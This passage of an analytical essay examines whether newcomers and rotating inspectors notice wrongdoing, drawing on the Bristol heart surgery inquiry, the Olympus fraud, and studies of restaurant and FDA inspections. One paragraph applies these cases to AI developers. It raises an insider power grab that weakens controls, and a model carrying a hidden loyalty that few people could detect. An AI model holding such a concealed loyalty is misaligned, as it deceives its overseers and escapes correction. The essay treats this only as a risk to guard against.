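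Other students describe how they responded to their distress. Mæland, Tingvatn and colleagues (2021), in *Nursing Education*, collected 36 stories from nursing students in Norway. The common theme was that the students knew what was right but ended up doing nothing. Third-year medical students in *The hidden curriculum in which medical students learn to understand and respond to unprofessional behavior* had come to see reporting as risky, with little or no reward. They talked to one another instead, partly to work out how to avoid similar situations. Their concerns circulated among people who had no power to act on them, much as Ebeling's did at Thiokol.

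A doctor's recollection in *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?* shows how easily silence can be mistaken for a failure to notice misconduct. As a first-year student in Iran, the doctor openly objected to a superior's unethical behavior. A few years later, as an intern, the doctor was furious to hear a colleague mock a patient's weight, but hid the anger to preserve a friendly relationship. The doctor looks back on this as a dramatic loss of sensitivity, but the anger shows that the doctor still noticed the misconduct. The doctor had become less willing to speak up, and a better reporting channel might have restored that willingness.

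### How long the opportunity lasts

Research on ordinary newcomers is less helpful on timing than its volume suggests, partly because researchers in this field study a different question. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, a meta-analysis by Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2024), starts from the importance of socializing newcomers effectively. Researchers count it as a success when a new employee understands the role, fits in and feels committed, whereas an organization that wants to preserve an outside view would like part of that process to go slowly. The surveys are also typically taken at a single point in time, according to Shank, so they can link a good induction to better adjustment but can't show when a workplace stops seeming strange.

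According to Shank's review, new employees tend to ask questions directly at first, then become more discreet as they realize that asking might hurt them socially. An employer who wants to hear naive questions should therefore invite them early.

The Union City and Boston studies suggest that this opportunity lasts between a few months and a year. If newcomers keep an outside view for six months, and an organization of constant size replaces a fifth of its staff each year, then roughly 10 percent of staff have such a view at any time. In a company that doubles in size each year, the share would be roughly 29 percent. These newcomers would also have the least access and influence, and in the fast-growing company many of their teachers would have arrived only months before them.

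Of the studies here, only the police study asked newcomers and experienced staff the same questions, so it comes closest to measuring how much of a group's standard newcomers adopt, though it doesn't give a precise share. After half a year, the recruits' attitudes were only beginning to resemble the veterans', and the recruits were still more motivated. If newcomers move toward a bad norm in the same way, replacing staff would weaken that norm more slowly than the turnover rate suggests.

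### Newcomers who change the place they join

Some researchers object that this picture makes newcomers too passive. Revsbæk (2014) argues in *Adjusting to the Emergent* that the usual question of whether the newcomer adapts to the organization or the organization to the newcomer is badly posed, because both happen in the same conversations. Revsbæk followed six people who joined the legal, personnel and supply departments of a global Danish manufacturer, and conducted 34 interviews with them, their colleagues and the managers who hired them. The company was changing at the time, and the newcomers adapted more to the changes under discussion than to established habits. In doing so, they altered how their departments worked.

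Six cases can show that this happens but not how often. They are also a problem for anyone who hopes that new staff will restrain their leaders, because these newcomers had most effect where the organization already wanted to change. Revsbæk advises managers who want innovation to give new people strategically important or unfamiliar work. If leaders want fewer controls, a newcomer who senses the coming change could help remove those controls.

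Other evidence suggests that capable people can keep their own standards. Shank describes research by Chen in which weak performers who joined strong teams improved, while strong performers who joined weak teams stayed strong. Performing well alone is easier than dissenting alone, since a hard worker in a lazy team doesn't have to accuse anyone. But the research does show that groups don't influence all newcomers equally.

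An organization could also change who teaches newcomers. In 1966 the sociologist Stanton Wheeler distinguished newcomers who learn from people already in the role from those who have no predecessors, and newcomers who join alone from those who join in a group. Shank infers that an organization with bad norms might bring in a group of new people and keep them away from the old staff. The newcomers would then miss much of what the old staff know, including the parts worth keeping. They can also teach one another bad norms, as recruits at Union City's academy did when they trained as a group and passed on the rule against informing.

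Students and recruits are new to their profession as well as to their workplace. They judge practice against lectures and ideals, which a veteran can dismiss as unrealistic. It is harder to dismiss someone who has done the same job elsewhere and seen it done better, like the anaesthetist who raised concerns about children's heart surgery in Bristol.

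## Two newcomers who noticed: Bristol and Olympus

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in September 1988. He had seen open-heart surgery at the Brompton Hospital in London, and he noticed straight away that operations on children took longer in Bristol. The children also spent longer on the heart-lung machine, which supplies the body with blood while the heart is still. Winkler writes in *Medical Ethics* that major operations lasted up to three times as long as similar ones at the Brompton. Bolsin worried for the children because longer operations carry higher risks.

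The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* gives the fullest account of what happened next. The public inquiry sat from 1998 to 2001 and collected 900,000 pages of documents. The panel stressed that this was not a story about bad people, and that the great majority of children who had heart surgery at Bristol were still alive. It also found that the hospital took years to treat the warnings seriously.

### What the death rates showed

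From 1984, Bristol was one of nine centres that the government funded to perform heart surgery on babies under one. Its doctors counted the deaths after open-heart surgery in this age group and for several years circulated the figures in annual reports. They could compare these with a national register, although its figures often came out late.

| Period | Death rate at Bristol | National rate |
|---|---|---|
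| 1984–87 | 27% | 22% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (for 1984–87) |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (for 1990) |

In 1988, the year Bolsin arrived, 11 of the 29 babies operated on at Bristol died, compared with the six or seven expected at the national rate. But if every operation carried the average risk, a unit doing 29 operations a year would have 11 or more deaths about one year in 26. With nine such units, the chance that at least one would have that many deaths in a given year is about 30 percent. Bristol's doctors knew that one bad year was therefore weak evidence.

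For that reason they also added several years together, and by 1989 the combined figures were consistently worse than the national average. A table the surgeons themselves prepared, available by mid-1991, put Bristol's death rate for 1984–89 at 32.2 percent, against 21.2 percent nationally. It also gave the much better figure for 1990. The BRI Inquiry concluded that the doctors drew false comfort from that year, which turned out to be an exception.

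Experts advising the inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. This count of "excess deaths" is a statistical estimate and can't be used to identify which children would have lived elsewhere. Bristol's death rate in those years was probably double that of England as a whole.

The experts described a failure to progress rather than necessarily a decline. Death rates were falling at other centres but not at Bristol. This helps explain why an outsider noticed. In the O-ring case, the useful comparison was with NASA's own past, when nobody expected any erosion. A comparison with Bristol's own past would have been much less alarming, because the main change had happened in other hospitals. Someone who had recently worked in one of them knew the right standard to compare Bristol against.

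### How the doctors explained the deaths

James Wisheart, the senior of the two surgeons who operated on children, attributed the gap to a small number of complex procedures. The surgeons said that Bristol's patients were sicker than average, a difference in what doctors call case mix. This was a reasonable argument, because the numbers were small, there was no agreed way to adjust for how ill the children were, and there was some indirect evidence that Bristol accepted children whom other units were less inclined to treat, including some with Down's syndrome.

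The inquiry's experts nevertheless found that case mix could not explain the difference. Even when they left out the two riskiest kinds of operation, they found considerable evidence that Bristol did worse. Alan Bryan, a heart surgeon at the hospital, told the inquiry that a doctor faced with poor results can either look for what the team is doing wrong or decide that the patients were bad cases and the team did its best. He thought Bristol had a culture of doing the second.

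The doctors also expected things to improve. Since the early 1980s, senior staff had wanted to bring children's heart care together on one site and hire a surgeon who operated only on children. Cardiologists worked at the children's hospital, while open-heart surgery took place several hundred yards away, down a steep hill. The plan took about 14 years to carry out. In the meantime, according to the BRI Inquiry, when someone warned that the service was unacceptable, senior people tended to hear a complaint that it was less than ideal, which they already knew.

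Even people outside the hospital could see the figures and draw a reassuring conclusion. In 1989 a report to the Department of Health showed that Bristol and one other unit had higher death rates than the rest. The following year Terence English, president of the Royal College of Surgeons, recommended that Bristol keep its funding but be pressed to do more operations. This was not unreasonable, since many doctors believed that surgeons who operated more often got better results, but it meant responding to the deaths by sending Bristol more babies.

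Bolsin wasn't the only newcomer who disagreed. The inquiry described a group of younger consultants, trained in major international centres, who thought the established doctors had fallen behind. The "old guard" thought the younger consultants weren't deferential enough. The hospital had several experienced people with a better standard of comparison, which is what advocates of hiring from outside usually ask for, but those people still needed someone with power to agree with them.

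### Whom Bolsin told

In the autumn of 1989, after writing a report on his first year, Bolsin took his concerns to Cedric Prys-Roberts, the professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep a record. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the manager who would become chief executive of the hospital trust. Bolsin wrote mainly about a statement he considered misleading in the hospitals' application for self-governing status, but he also mentioned that the death rate for babies was among the highest in the country and that somebody should address it.

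Roylance treated it as a letter about the application. The inquiry doubted that the warning was clear or strong enough to make him investigate. Even so, Bolsin said Wisheart called him in and rebuked him for taking the matter to "outsiders," who apparently included Roylance. Wisheart denied that this meeting happened, but Brian Williams, who chaired the anaesthetists' division, remembered Wisheart being annoyed about the letter.

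In 1991 Bolsin drafted the minutes of a meeting to review results, and wrote that people had thought the death rate was approaching "crisis proportions." A colleague told him the minutes were unrepresentative and never to produce them again. At another meeting that year, by Bolsin's account, the president of the national anaesthetists' association, who also worked at Bristol, told him to keep his head down. Nobody said he was wrong to collect information, and colleagues kept telling him to check it and discuss it openly, although open discussion was difficult at the hospital.

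In July 1992 Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began to tabulate the results of open-heart surgery on 233 children over the previous two years. They didn't tell the surgeons, because Bolsin thought he and Black might lose access to the records. They made a serious mistake by misclassifying four deaths, which made Bristol look worse than the rest of the country at repairing a hole between the heart's lower chambers. According to the BRI Inquiry, they withdrew the comparison when someone pointed this out. The panel judged the data broadly accurate, and noted that Bolsin was trying to start a discussion, not publish a paper.

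Bolsin's secrecy may have delayed the response. Several colleagues urged him to show the surgeons his figures. Wisheart, who said he first heard of them in February 1995, might have dismissed them, but the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, was more open to criticism. He had halted his program of newborn "switch" operations, which correct transposed arteries, after five babies died. He then trained further in Birmingham and eventually gave up the operation in newborns. The inquiry thought things might have gone differently if Bolsin had approached Dhasmana.

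Bolsin's concerns reached more and more people, but often in a weaker form. In July 1992, for example, an anaesthetist at another Bristol hospital wrote to English about the "great anxieties" of colleagues at the Infirmary. The letter prompted English to look again at a table of death rates in which Bristol was the worst of the centres. He asked Norman Halliday, the official who served the committee that funded these centres, to pass on his reservations. English said he had specifically mentioned the death rates, but Halliday remembered a concern about the low number of operations. The committee never learned what English's reservations were.

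Halliday had also heard about Bristol in 1986, when a Welsh professor wrote that its surgery had a reputation as the worst in the country. Halliday said at the time that he couldn't take the matter further without supporting evidence. He also suspected the professor's motive, because Wales wanted its own heart centre. In 1992 a colleague gave him Bristol's death rates, and he said that figures were of little value unless somebody told him they indicated a problem. By then he had received both the accusation and the figures, and the inquiry pointed out the contradiction in his responses.

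By the end of 1993 several senior surgeons shared Bolsin's worries. Two professors, Gianni Angelini and John Farndon, went to see Wisheart about them, and according to Bryan, Angelini said afterward that Wisheart had talked to them like schoolboys. At a special meeting in January 1994, Bolsin presented no data. Another anaesthetist, Stephen Pryn, tried to challenge Wisheart's figures from rough notes, confused two age groups, and sat down. In April, the head of the anaesthetists arranged a private dinner so that Bolsin and Angelini could talk to Wisheart. When he asked whether there were any concerns, neither answered, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later, Wisheart told the trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

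That July, Bolsin gave an envelope of data to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health. Doyle filed it without reading it, which the inquiry called seriously inappropriate. He did write to Angelini asking for reassurance that the hospital was dealing with the problem, and the hospital replied that it would appoint a new surgeon and move the service. But five months earlier, Bolsin himself had told another official at the department that further investigation would bring little benefit for the moment, since the trust had promised to act.

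### The operation that ended the argument

In January 1995 Dhasmana planned a switch operation on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. Angelini tried to persuade Wisheart that it would be unwise to go ahead, and Bolsin told Doyle about the planned operation. On January 11, the day before it was due, nine doctors met to decide whether to proceed. A cardiologist advised that the case was urgent, and everyone agreed that there was no clinical reason not to operate, since Dhasmana's results with older babies were within an acceptable range. Only Bolsin opposed going ahead, and he did so on wider grounds.

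Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the unit, but he didn't tell the meeting because he thought the news would put more pressure on Dhasmana. The inquiry had little doubt that the doctors would have made other arrangements if they had known. Joshua died on the operating table the next day.

Within weeks, Roylance commissioned two specialists from other children's heart units, the surgeon Marc de Leval and the cardiologist Stewart Hunter. He asked Wisheart to organize their review, even though Wisheart had an obvious interest in its outcome. The reviewers visited in February, concluded there was a problem with the results, and said the most important step was to appoint a surgeon with a proven record at a major centre. The hospital agreed to postpone complex operations until the new surgeon arrived, or to send urgent cases elsewhere.

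Nearly six and a half years had passed since Bolsin arrived. Welsh officials who inspected the unit in 1986 had achieved much less. They admired its equipment and accepted the surgeons' explanation about case mix. De Leval and Hunter knew the specialty far better, but they also came after a child's death, with the Department of Health pressing for a review, so their expertise doesn't fully explain why their visit achieved more.

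Bolsin kept his outside view far longer than the few months that the studies of police recruits and medical students would suggest. He was already fully trained, so colleagues found it harder to attribute his doubts to inexperience. He began keeping records early, and in 1991 he also became national coordinator for collecting results in adult heart surgery, so he regularly saw figures from other hospitals. The silent dinner suggests that he was less consistent in speaking up than in his judgment.

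### Olympus and its hidden losses

Staff at Bristol could read its death rates in annual reports. At Olympus, the Japanese maker of cameras and medical endoscopes, a few executives had spent more than a decade hiding investment losses from the staff, the shareholders and most of the board.

The losses came from financial speculation that went wrong around 1990. Olympus sold the bad investments to outside funds for more than they were worth, and secretly arranged the money the funds used to pay. This removed the losses from Olympus's accounts, but the funds still held them. To cover them, Olympus later overpaid for companies and for advice on buying them, and some of this money went back to the funds through intermediaries. Olympus recorded the overpayment as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. It could then write off the goodwill as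 if the purchases had simply performed badly.

Michael Woodford became president of Olympus in April 2011. That summer a small Japanese magazine, *FACTA*, published an article on the company's strange acquisitions. Woodford, who is British and couldn't read Japanese, read it in translation. None of his senior colleagues had mentioned it to him. He asked the chairman, Tsuyoshi Kikukawa, and another senior executive, Hisashi Mori, to explain.

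Woodford wanted to know why Olympus had paid more than ¥70 billion for three small companies with hardly any sales, whose products included face cream and plastic containers for microwave ovens. He also asked about some $687 million in payments to an adviser on the purchase of Gyrus, a British medical equipment company that had cost about $2 billion. The payments were about a third of the price, while a fee of one or two percent would have been $20 million to $40 million. He asked who had received the money, and nobody gave him a satisfactory answer.

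He put his questions in letters copied to the directors and the company's auditor. He then commissioned a report on the Gyrus payments from the accounting firm PwC, and called on Kikukawa and Mori to resign. The board dismissed him on October 14. Olympus said his management style had caused a rift with the other directors. Woodford gave his documents to the *Financial Times*, and by early November he had met British and American authorities, according to GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan’s governance*.

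Olympus at first defended the payments, but in November it admitted that it had used them to cover hidden losses. On December 6, a committee of outside lawyers and an accountant, chaired by a former Supreme Court judge, reported that the company had concealed losses of up to ¥134.8 billion, or about $1.7 billion (*Panel Releases Findings in Olympus Case*, 2011). The committee called the management "rotten to the core" (quoted in *3rd-party panel calls Olympus management ‘rotten’*, Foreign Policy Blogs, 2011). On December 14, Olympus filed corrected accounts for the previous five years (Jimi, *Remarks by Shozaburo Jimi, Minister of State for Financial Services*, 2011).

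### What kind of newness mattered

Woodford was not new to Olympus. He had joined KeyMed, its British medical subsidiary, in 1981, and had run Olympus's European business. If unfamiliarity with the company's habits were what led people to object, he should have been one of the last to do so.

Being new to the presidency helped Woodford. As president he could demand documents and pay for an outside report, which a manager of a foreign subsidiary could not easily have done. He had played no part in approving the payments, so he could ask about them without admitting a mistake of his own, while most of his fellow directors had something to lose by asking. He had also worked mainly in Britain and Germany, so he had less reason to feel loyal to the executives in Tokyo.

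However, Woodford's position alone didn't reveal the scheme to him. He had been president for months when he learned of the article, and the magazine's reporter had got the story from someone inside Olympus. The first person known to have recognized the problem and passed it on was an employee without the authority to act on it, and Woodford, who had that authority, didn't know the facts until the article appeared.

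Robert McKinlay became chairman of the Bristol hospital trust in July 1994. By his own account, he had told Roylance by Christmas that he wanted an independent outside inquiry. Roylance denied this, but the BRI Inquiry preferred McKinlay's account. Bolsin had been unable to bring about such an inquiry in six years, while McKinlay did so in about six months. McKinlay could build on what Bolsin and others had already done, so a new chairman in 1988 might not have acted as quickly. Still, the comparison suggests that an organization gets more from a newcomer who can order a review than from one who has to ask for it.

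### The auditor that objected in 2009

Two years before Olympus dismissed Woodford, it parted with another critic, its auditor KPMG AZSA, the Japanese member of the KPMG network. In 1999, AZSA had found part of the hidden losses and made Olympus report a loss of about ¥17 billion, but it didn't discover the rest.

While auditing the accounts for the year to March 2009, AZSA questioned both the prices Olympus had paid for the three small companies and the payments to the adviser on Gyrus. Olympus wrote off about three-quarters of what it had spent on the three companies. Its statutory auditors, a board that monitors the directors under Japanese law, also asked a panel of outside experts to look at the deals. In May the panel reported finding no misconduct. AZSA then signed the accounts without a qualification, so shareholders read nothing about its objections.

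Olympus replaced AZSA with Ernst & Young ShinNihon that summer and publicly gave the end of AZSA's term as the reason. But auditors in Japan serve one-year terms that normally renew automatically, so the end of a term explains little about why Olympus changed auditors. The timing makes it likely that AZSA lost the work because of the dispute.

The new firm started with accounts that its predecessor, AZSA, had approved and a panel's opinion that the deals were proper, but it needed a full explanation of why AZSA had been suspicious. An incoming auditor should ask the outgoing one about disagreements with management, but a short answer can leave out most of what made a disagreement serious. In December 2011 the accountants' professional body, JICPA (2011), noted that the committee's report had raised issues about the audit firms and said it was investigating their past work. The following July,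 Japan's financial regulator ordered both firms to improve their procedures and criticized, among other things, how they had handled the change of auditor.

ShinNihon approved the accounts for the next two years. In that time Olympus paid a further $620 million to buy back preference shares that the Gyrus adviser had received as part of its fee, which accounts for most of the $687 million. Changing the auditor therefore worked for the executives, who got a new, independent reviewer that knew less than the old one. A fixed rotation schedule would at least stop managers from choosing when to change auditors.

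AZSA might not have exposed the fraud if it had stayed, since it had already signed the 2009 accounts. But it would have started the next audit aware of its earlier doubts, and Olympus would have had to explain the share purchase to auditors who had already objected to the underlying deal.

Information can also be lost unintentionally in a handover. In May 1994 the chairman of the Bristol trust asked Angelini to put his concerns about children's heart surgery in a letter. Angelini and a colleague wrote one, but the chairman was on leave and about to step down. The chairman later had no memory of seeing the letter, and Roylance said he never saw it. McKinlay took over as chairman about a month later and had to hear about the problem from Angelini and Farndon in person that September.

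Olympus tried to get rid of Woodford the way it had got rid of AZSA, but this time it failed because he had documents and was willing to make them public. AZSA was bound by a professional duty of confidentiality, and its objections were treated as settled once it had approved the accounts. Leaders can remove an objector much more easily when the objector has already signed off on the accounts and leaves quietly.

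### An open practice and a secret scheme

The two organizations failed at different steps. In Bristol, anybody who had worked in a better unit could fairly easily notice the high death rate, and the hospital's own reports contained the evidence, but it was hard to get agreement that the deaths showed something wrong. The doctors had an explanation that they seem to have believed, and it took statisticians with years of data to rule it out. At Olympus, the hard part was finding out about the payments. Once Woodford understood their size, he could see without statistics that they were suspicious, and the company never found an innocent explanation that lasted.

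A newcomer's standard of comparison is therefore most useful against a practice that people follow openly. Against a secret scheme, access to records and a source among the people who handle them matter more, and a long-serving employee may be better placed than a newcomer to provide them.

Reporting concerns internally was a problem in both places because the people who received the reports had a stake in the answer. At Bristol, Roylance relied on Wisheart for advice about the heart unit. The health service's official procedure for concerns about a doctor involved three senior colleagues, and Wisheart at one time held two of the posts from which hospitals chose them. At Olympus, Woodford was questioning the chairman about the chairman's own decisions. Both newcomers eventually got a response by involving people outside the organization.

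The outside response was much faster at Olympus, which had filed corrected accounts within two months of Woodford losing his job. At Bristol, the response took more than six years. Part of the reason is that payments leave records, which can show whether an unexplained payment of hundreds of millions of dollars was proper. It is harder to judge whether a death rate is too high, because there is no obvious threshold and any single death may have been unavoidable. Woodford was also a dismissed company president whose story made front pages, while Bolsin was a consultant trying to keep his job.

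An insider power grab at an AI developer could resemble either case. Staff could openly defend weaker controls on a chief executive's team as a business necessity, much as the Bristol surgeons defended their results, and a new hire from a stricter company might notice the weakness. A hidden loyalty in a model would be closer to the Olympus scheme, because few people would know about it and even a newcomer with excellent judgment might never see any evidence of it.

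### The newcomers who gave up

Stories like these give a misleading idea of how newcomers behave, because people who notice a problem and then drop it rarely leave a record. Suppose 100 newcomers recognize serious wrongdoing, 90 leave or keep quiet, and 10 persist until the matter becomes public. Anyone who studies the public cases will see only those 10, and may conclude that newcomers who notice wrongdoing usually persist.

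The BRI Inquiry is valuable partly because it had the powers and time to find some of the others who had concerns. In 1991 a group of young anaesthetists from Bristol took their worries to a professor in Southampton, who wrote to Prys-Roberts and offered help. The inquiry's account does not name the anaesthetists, and it is unclear what came of the offer. Martin Elliott, a surgeon at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, visited Bristol while considering a professorship there. He decided not to apply, and warned Wisheart in writing that splitting children's heart surgery between two sites was potentially dangerous. His decision was sensible, but it meant the hospital lost a critic who had noticed a problem before taking a job there.

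Two senior operating-theatre nurses, Kay Armstrong and Mona Herborn, were worried about the death rates by 1992. They discussed the rates with Bolsin, but felt that the only way to show their unhappiness was to stop assisting at switch operations. Another nurse, Fiona Thomas, felt able to describe the disorganization in intensive care only when the outside reviewers arrived in 1995. Without a public inquiry, few people would have known that these nurses had noticed the problems.

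Bolsin could easily have been one of the people who left no record. In mid-1992 he applied for a post in Oxford and didn't get it, and that July he and Black began tabulating their figures. If he had moved, someone else might or might not have collected the data. He was working in Geelong, Australia, when he replied to a defender of the surgeons in *The Bristol cardiac disaster* (Bolsin, 1998).

Successes can be just as hard to find. If a new doctor mentions that operations seem slow, and the surgeons look into it and improve, there is no inquiry and no newspaper story. Newcomers whose suspicions turn out to be wrong also tend to go unrecorded. So Bristol and Olympus can show how a newcomer's warning moves through an organization and where it stops, but not how often newcomers succeed. Inspectors provide better evidence on that question because they have to report on every visit, even when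 they find nothing.

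## Inspectors on first and repeat visits

Florida restaurant inspectors fill in the same 55-item form at every visit, so the state's records cover uneventful visits as well as alarming ones. The records also show what happens when the same inspector keeps returning to a restaurant. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) analyzed 426,831 of these unannounced inspections, which 358 inspectors carried out at about 61,000 restaurants between 2003 and 2010.

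Inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations on their first visit to a restaurant, 27 percent more than the 7.38 they reported on repeat visits. Most inspectors making first visits were already experienced, since the average report came from someone who had done about 1,500 inspections. The comparison can therefore separate unfamiliarity with a place from inexperience, which the studies of medical students and police recruits couldn't do.

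The same inspector usually visited a restaurant three or four times before a replacement came. The number of reported violations jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply at that inspector's second visit, and then hardly changed until the next replacement. Jin and Lee measured the drop for critical violations, which include pests and unsafe wiring and averaged 1.62 per visit. They compared each restaurant with itself and allowed for how strict each inspector generally was. Inspectors reported 0.29 fewer critical violations on their second visit than on their first, or 17.8 percent of the average. The number fell by only 0.013 between the second and third visits.

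Although some restaurants surely fixed what the inspector had found, lasting repairs can't fully explain the drop, because the number went back up for the next inspector.

### Catering to the inspector, or fading attention

Jin and Lee consider two better explanations. One is that restaurants learn to cater to the inspector they expect. If an inspector cares about bathrooms and rarely checks food temperatures, the owner scrubs the bathroom and neglects the refrigerator. A new inspector who checks refrigerators then finds a lot wrong. On this account, the old inspector was as careful as ever.

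The other explanation is that inspectors are less attentive when they return. On a first visit they don't know where the problems are, so they look everywhere. The next time, they go back to where they found something before and skim the rest. This may be a sensible use of limited time, or people may dislike contradicting their own earlier findings. Jin and Lee don't try to decide between these.

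To separate catering from attention, they estimated how strict each inspector was across all the restaurants that person visited. They did this separately for critical violations, for "risk factors" such as food at the wrong temperature, and for the remaining, less serious violations. Leaving out the control variables, their model is roughly

log(expected violations) = *s* + *d* × (*s* − *s*′) + *n* × (1 if this is a first visit, otherwise 0)

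where *s* is the current inspector's strictness and *s*′ is the strictness of whoever came last time. If restaurants cater to the old inspector, a much stricter successor should find more than strictness alone would predict, and *d* should be large. If first visits simply get more attention, *n* should be large whoever came before.

The estimate of *d* was tiny for critical violations, about zero for risk factors and slightly negative for less serious violations. An inspector who was 65 percent stricter than the previous one found only 1.9 percent more critical violations than strictness alone would predict. The first-visit effect was much larger. Compared with the previous inspector's second visit, a new inspector reported 17.5 percent more critical violations, 14.6 percent more risk factors and 12.7 percent more of the less serious violations. Jin and Lee conclude that fading attention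 explains about half to two-thirds of the 27 percent gap in the raw figures. They attribute the rest to trends over time and to differences between restaurants and between inspectors.

The model may overstate the effect of fresh attention. It measures how strict inspectors are within a broad category, but two equally strict inspectors can focus on different items. A restaurant that had catered to one would then do badly with the other, and the model would attribute the difference to fresh attention. Jin and Lee checked this by examining four common items separately. New inspectors reported more violations of all four, but the excess ranged from 16.7 percent for labels and date marks to 3.8 percent for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food. The 3.8 percent is far below the 12.7 percent for its category, so catering probably matters more for some items than the main result suggests.

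The files also record only what inspectors wrote down. An inspector who has got to know the owner might notice a dirty shelf and mention it to the owner without citing it. The report would be the same as if the inspector had never looked at the shelf, so a reader can't tell a failure to notice from a failure to report.

Still, if most of the effect is attention, it fades very quickly. Inspections were about six months apart on average, and a single earlier visit removed nearly all of a stranger's advantage. Police recruits in Union City also took about six months to start sharing the veterans' outlook, but they worked among veterans every day. The inspectors had the complete written standard on their form and still reported less on repeat visits, so giving reviewers a checklist may not be enough to prevent drift. An inspector stationed permanently at a nuclear plant or a bank would have a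 stranger's advantage only at the start.

### Bribery and selective assignment

Regulatory capture means that inspectors come to serve the businesses they are supposed to check. Jin and Lee reject this explanation for Florida because restaurants had little to gain from it. Only 1.6 percent of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount. Restaurants could also appeal. An owner who wanted to bribe an inspector would have had a strong reason to do so at the first visit, when the report was likely to be longest.

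This is a good argument against bribery but a weaker one against ordinary friendliness, which costs the owner nothing and usually takes more than one meeting to develop.

The agency does not seem to have sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants, which would have made them look more observant than they were. A restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was slightly less likely to get a new inspector next time. The agency mostly assigned inspectors to areas near their homes, and restaurants got a new one when someone in the area left or joined, which had nothing to do with how clean any one kitchen was. When Jin and Lee used only the changes of inspector that local departures and arrivals could predict, they found about the same number of extra critical violations on first visits as before (0.27 per visit).

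### What constant rotation would do in Florida

Jin and Lee then simulated a system that assigned inspectors at random within each district. More than 80 percent of inspections would be first visits, up from 27 percent. Inspectors would report 17.6 percent more critical violations and 11.3 percent more of the least serious kind, mostly because of fresh attention.

Another simulation made every inspector as strict as the strictest of the 358 in the data. Reported critical violations would rise from 1.62 per visit to 5.02, compared with 1.90 under random assignment, which is twelve times the gain from rotation. If training inspectors to be that strict cost more than twelve times as much as rotation, rotation would find more critical violations per dollar. However, nobody knows whether training could make an average inspector that strict, or whether the strictest inspector was right. When the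 simulation instead made every inspector as strict as the average one, reported violations fell slightly.

The rotation estimate may be too high because it relies on inspections from years when restaurants could usually expect an inspector they had met before. If owners knew that a different inspector would come every time, they might clean more thoroughly. Inspectors would then find fewer violations than the simulation predicts, even though public health had improved. Rotation would also require more travel, so the agency would have to hire more inspectors or do fewer inspections.

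### Medical device plants and their recalls

The inspector whose attention is in doubt also writes the restaurant's list of violations. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, used a measure that didn't come from the inspector: product recalls. They studied whether Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of plants that make medical devices for the US market predicted later recalls. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering, in *UI study*, that fewer violations could simply mean that a plant had improved, whereas a recall is hard to manipulate.

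INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) covers 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years. An investigator's verdict after a first visit to a plant was a good guide to the risk of a recall, but the verdicts became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Whatever the verdict, the recall rate was 21 percent higher after the investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third than after the first.

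Ball and Siemsen emphasize slightly different reasons. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), that the findings suggest a risk of complacency among inspectors. Siemsen suggested in the INFORMS release that plant managers get to know the investigator and let their standards slip. Both could easily happen together, but the second is worse. In Florida, a less attentive inspector might only have produced a less complete list. If Siemsen is right, the familiar investigator's visits led to conditions that made more products unsafe.

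The researchers estimate that a rotation in which no investigator inspected the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year (20 percent) and cost the FDA an extra $800,000 in travel, or about $8,000 per recall prevented. The travel figure excludes the time a new investigator needs to learn how a complicated plant works, but the price would be low even at several times that amount. The estimated reduction in recalls holds only if repeat visits by the same investigator cause recalls.

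### Do repeat visits cause recalls?

The FDA did not assign its investigators at random, so the pattern could have arisen because it sent the same person back to plants that were already in trouble. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* makes this less likely. Neither a plant's recalls over the previous three years nor the result of its previous inspection predicted whether an investigator would have more experience of that plant. The link between repeat visits and recalls was also about as strong in routine surveillance inspections as in compliance inspections, although plants in trouble would presumably get more compliance inspections.

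Investigators had made about a third more previous visits to plants whose devices had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which it reserves for the riskiest products. Ball and colleagues adjusted for this, but two implant plants can still differ in ways the data don't capture. If plants that were harder to inspect kept the same investigator for longer, some of the 57 percent would have nothing to do with familiarity.

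The pattern remained when the researchers compared each investigator's repeat visits with the same person's first visits. They made this comparison to test whether a few poor investigators who happened to make many repeat visits could have produced it.

The most informative test separated repeat visits in which the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection (73 percent) from those in which someone else had inspected the plant in between (27 percent). Each consecutive return was associated with a recall rate about 22 percent higher, and each return after a colleague's visit with a rate about 40 percent lower. Troubled plants would be unlikely to attract only consecutive visits, so this result favors familiarity as the cause of the higher rate.

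It also suggests that the best reviewer might be someone who returns after a colleague's inspection. That person remembers how the plant used to be, which a newcomer can't, and has less reason to assume that nothing has changed. The plant's managers also can't count on seeing the same person each time. Ball and colleagues therefore propose a rule that nobody inspects the same plant twice in a row, as an alternative to full rotation. But the data contain only 423 of these return visits, and a 40 percent reduction is suspiciously large for such a small change in scheduling. The FDA may have arranged these visits for reasons that also made recalls less likely.

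The sample is also small for later visits. There were 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 after that. The 21 percent figure is much better supported than the 57 percent figure.

Investigators who knew a plant well were about as likely as newcomers to conclude that it needed official action, the FDA's most serious verdict. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on leniency. If plants were getting worse and investigators noticed this as well as before, serious verdicts should have become more common. Instead, their rate held steady while the rate of recalls rose, as would be expected if plants relaxed and familiar investigators missed it. The estimate is imprecise, though, and is consistent with the odds of a serious verdict falling by a fifth or rising by a quarter with each visit.

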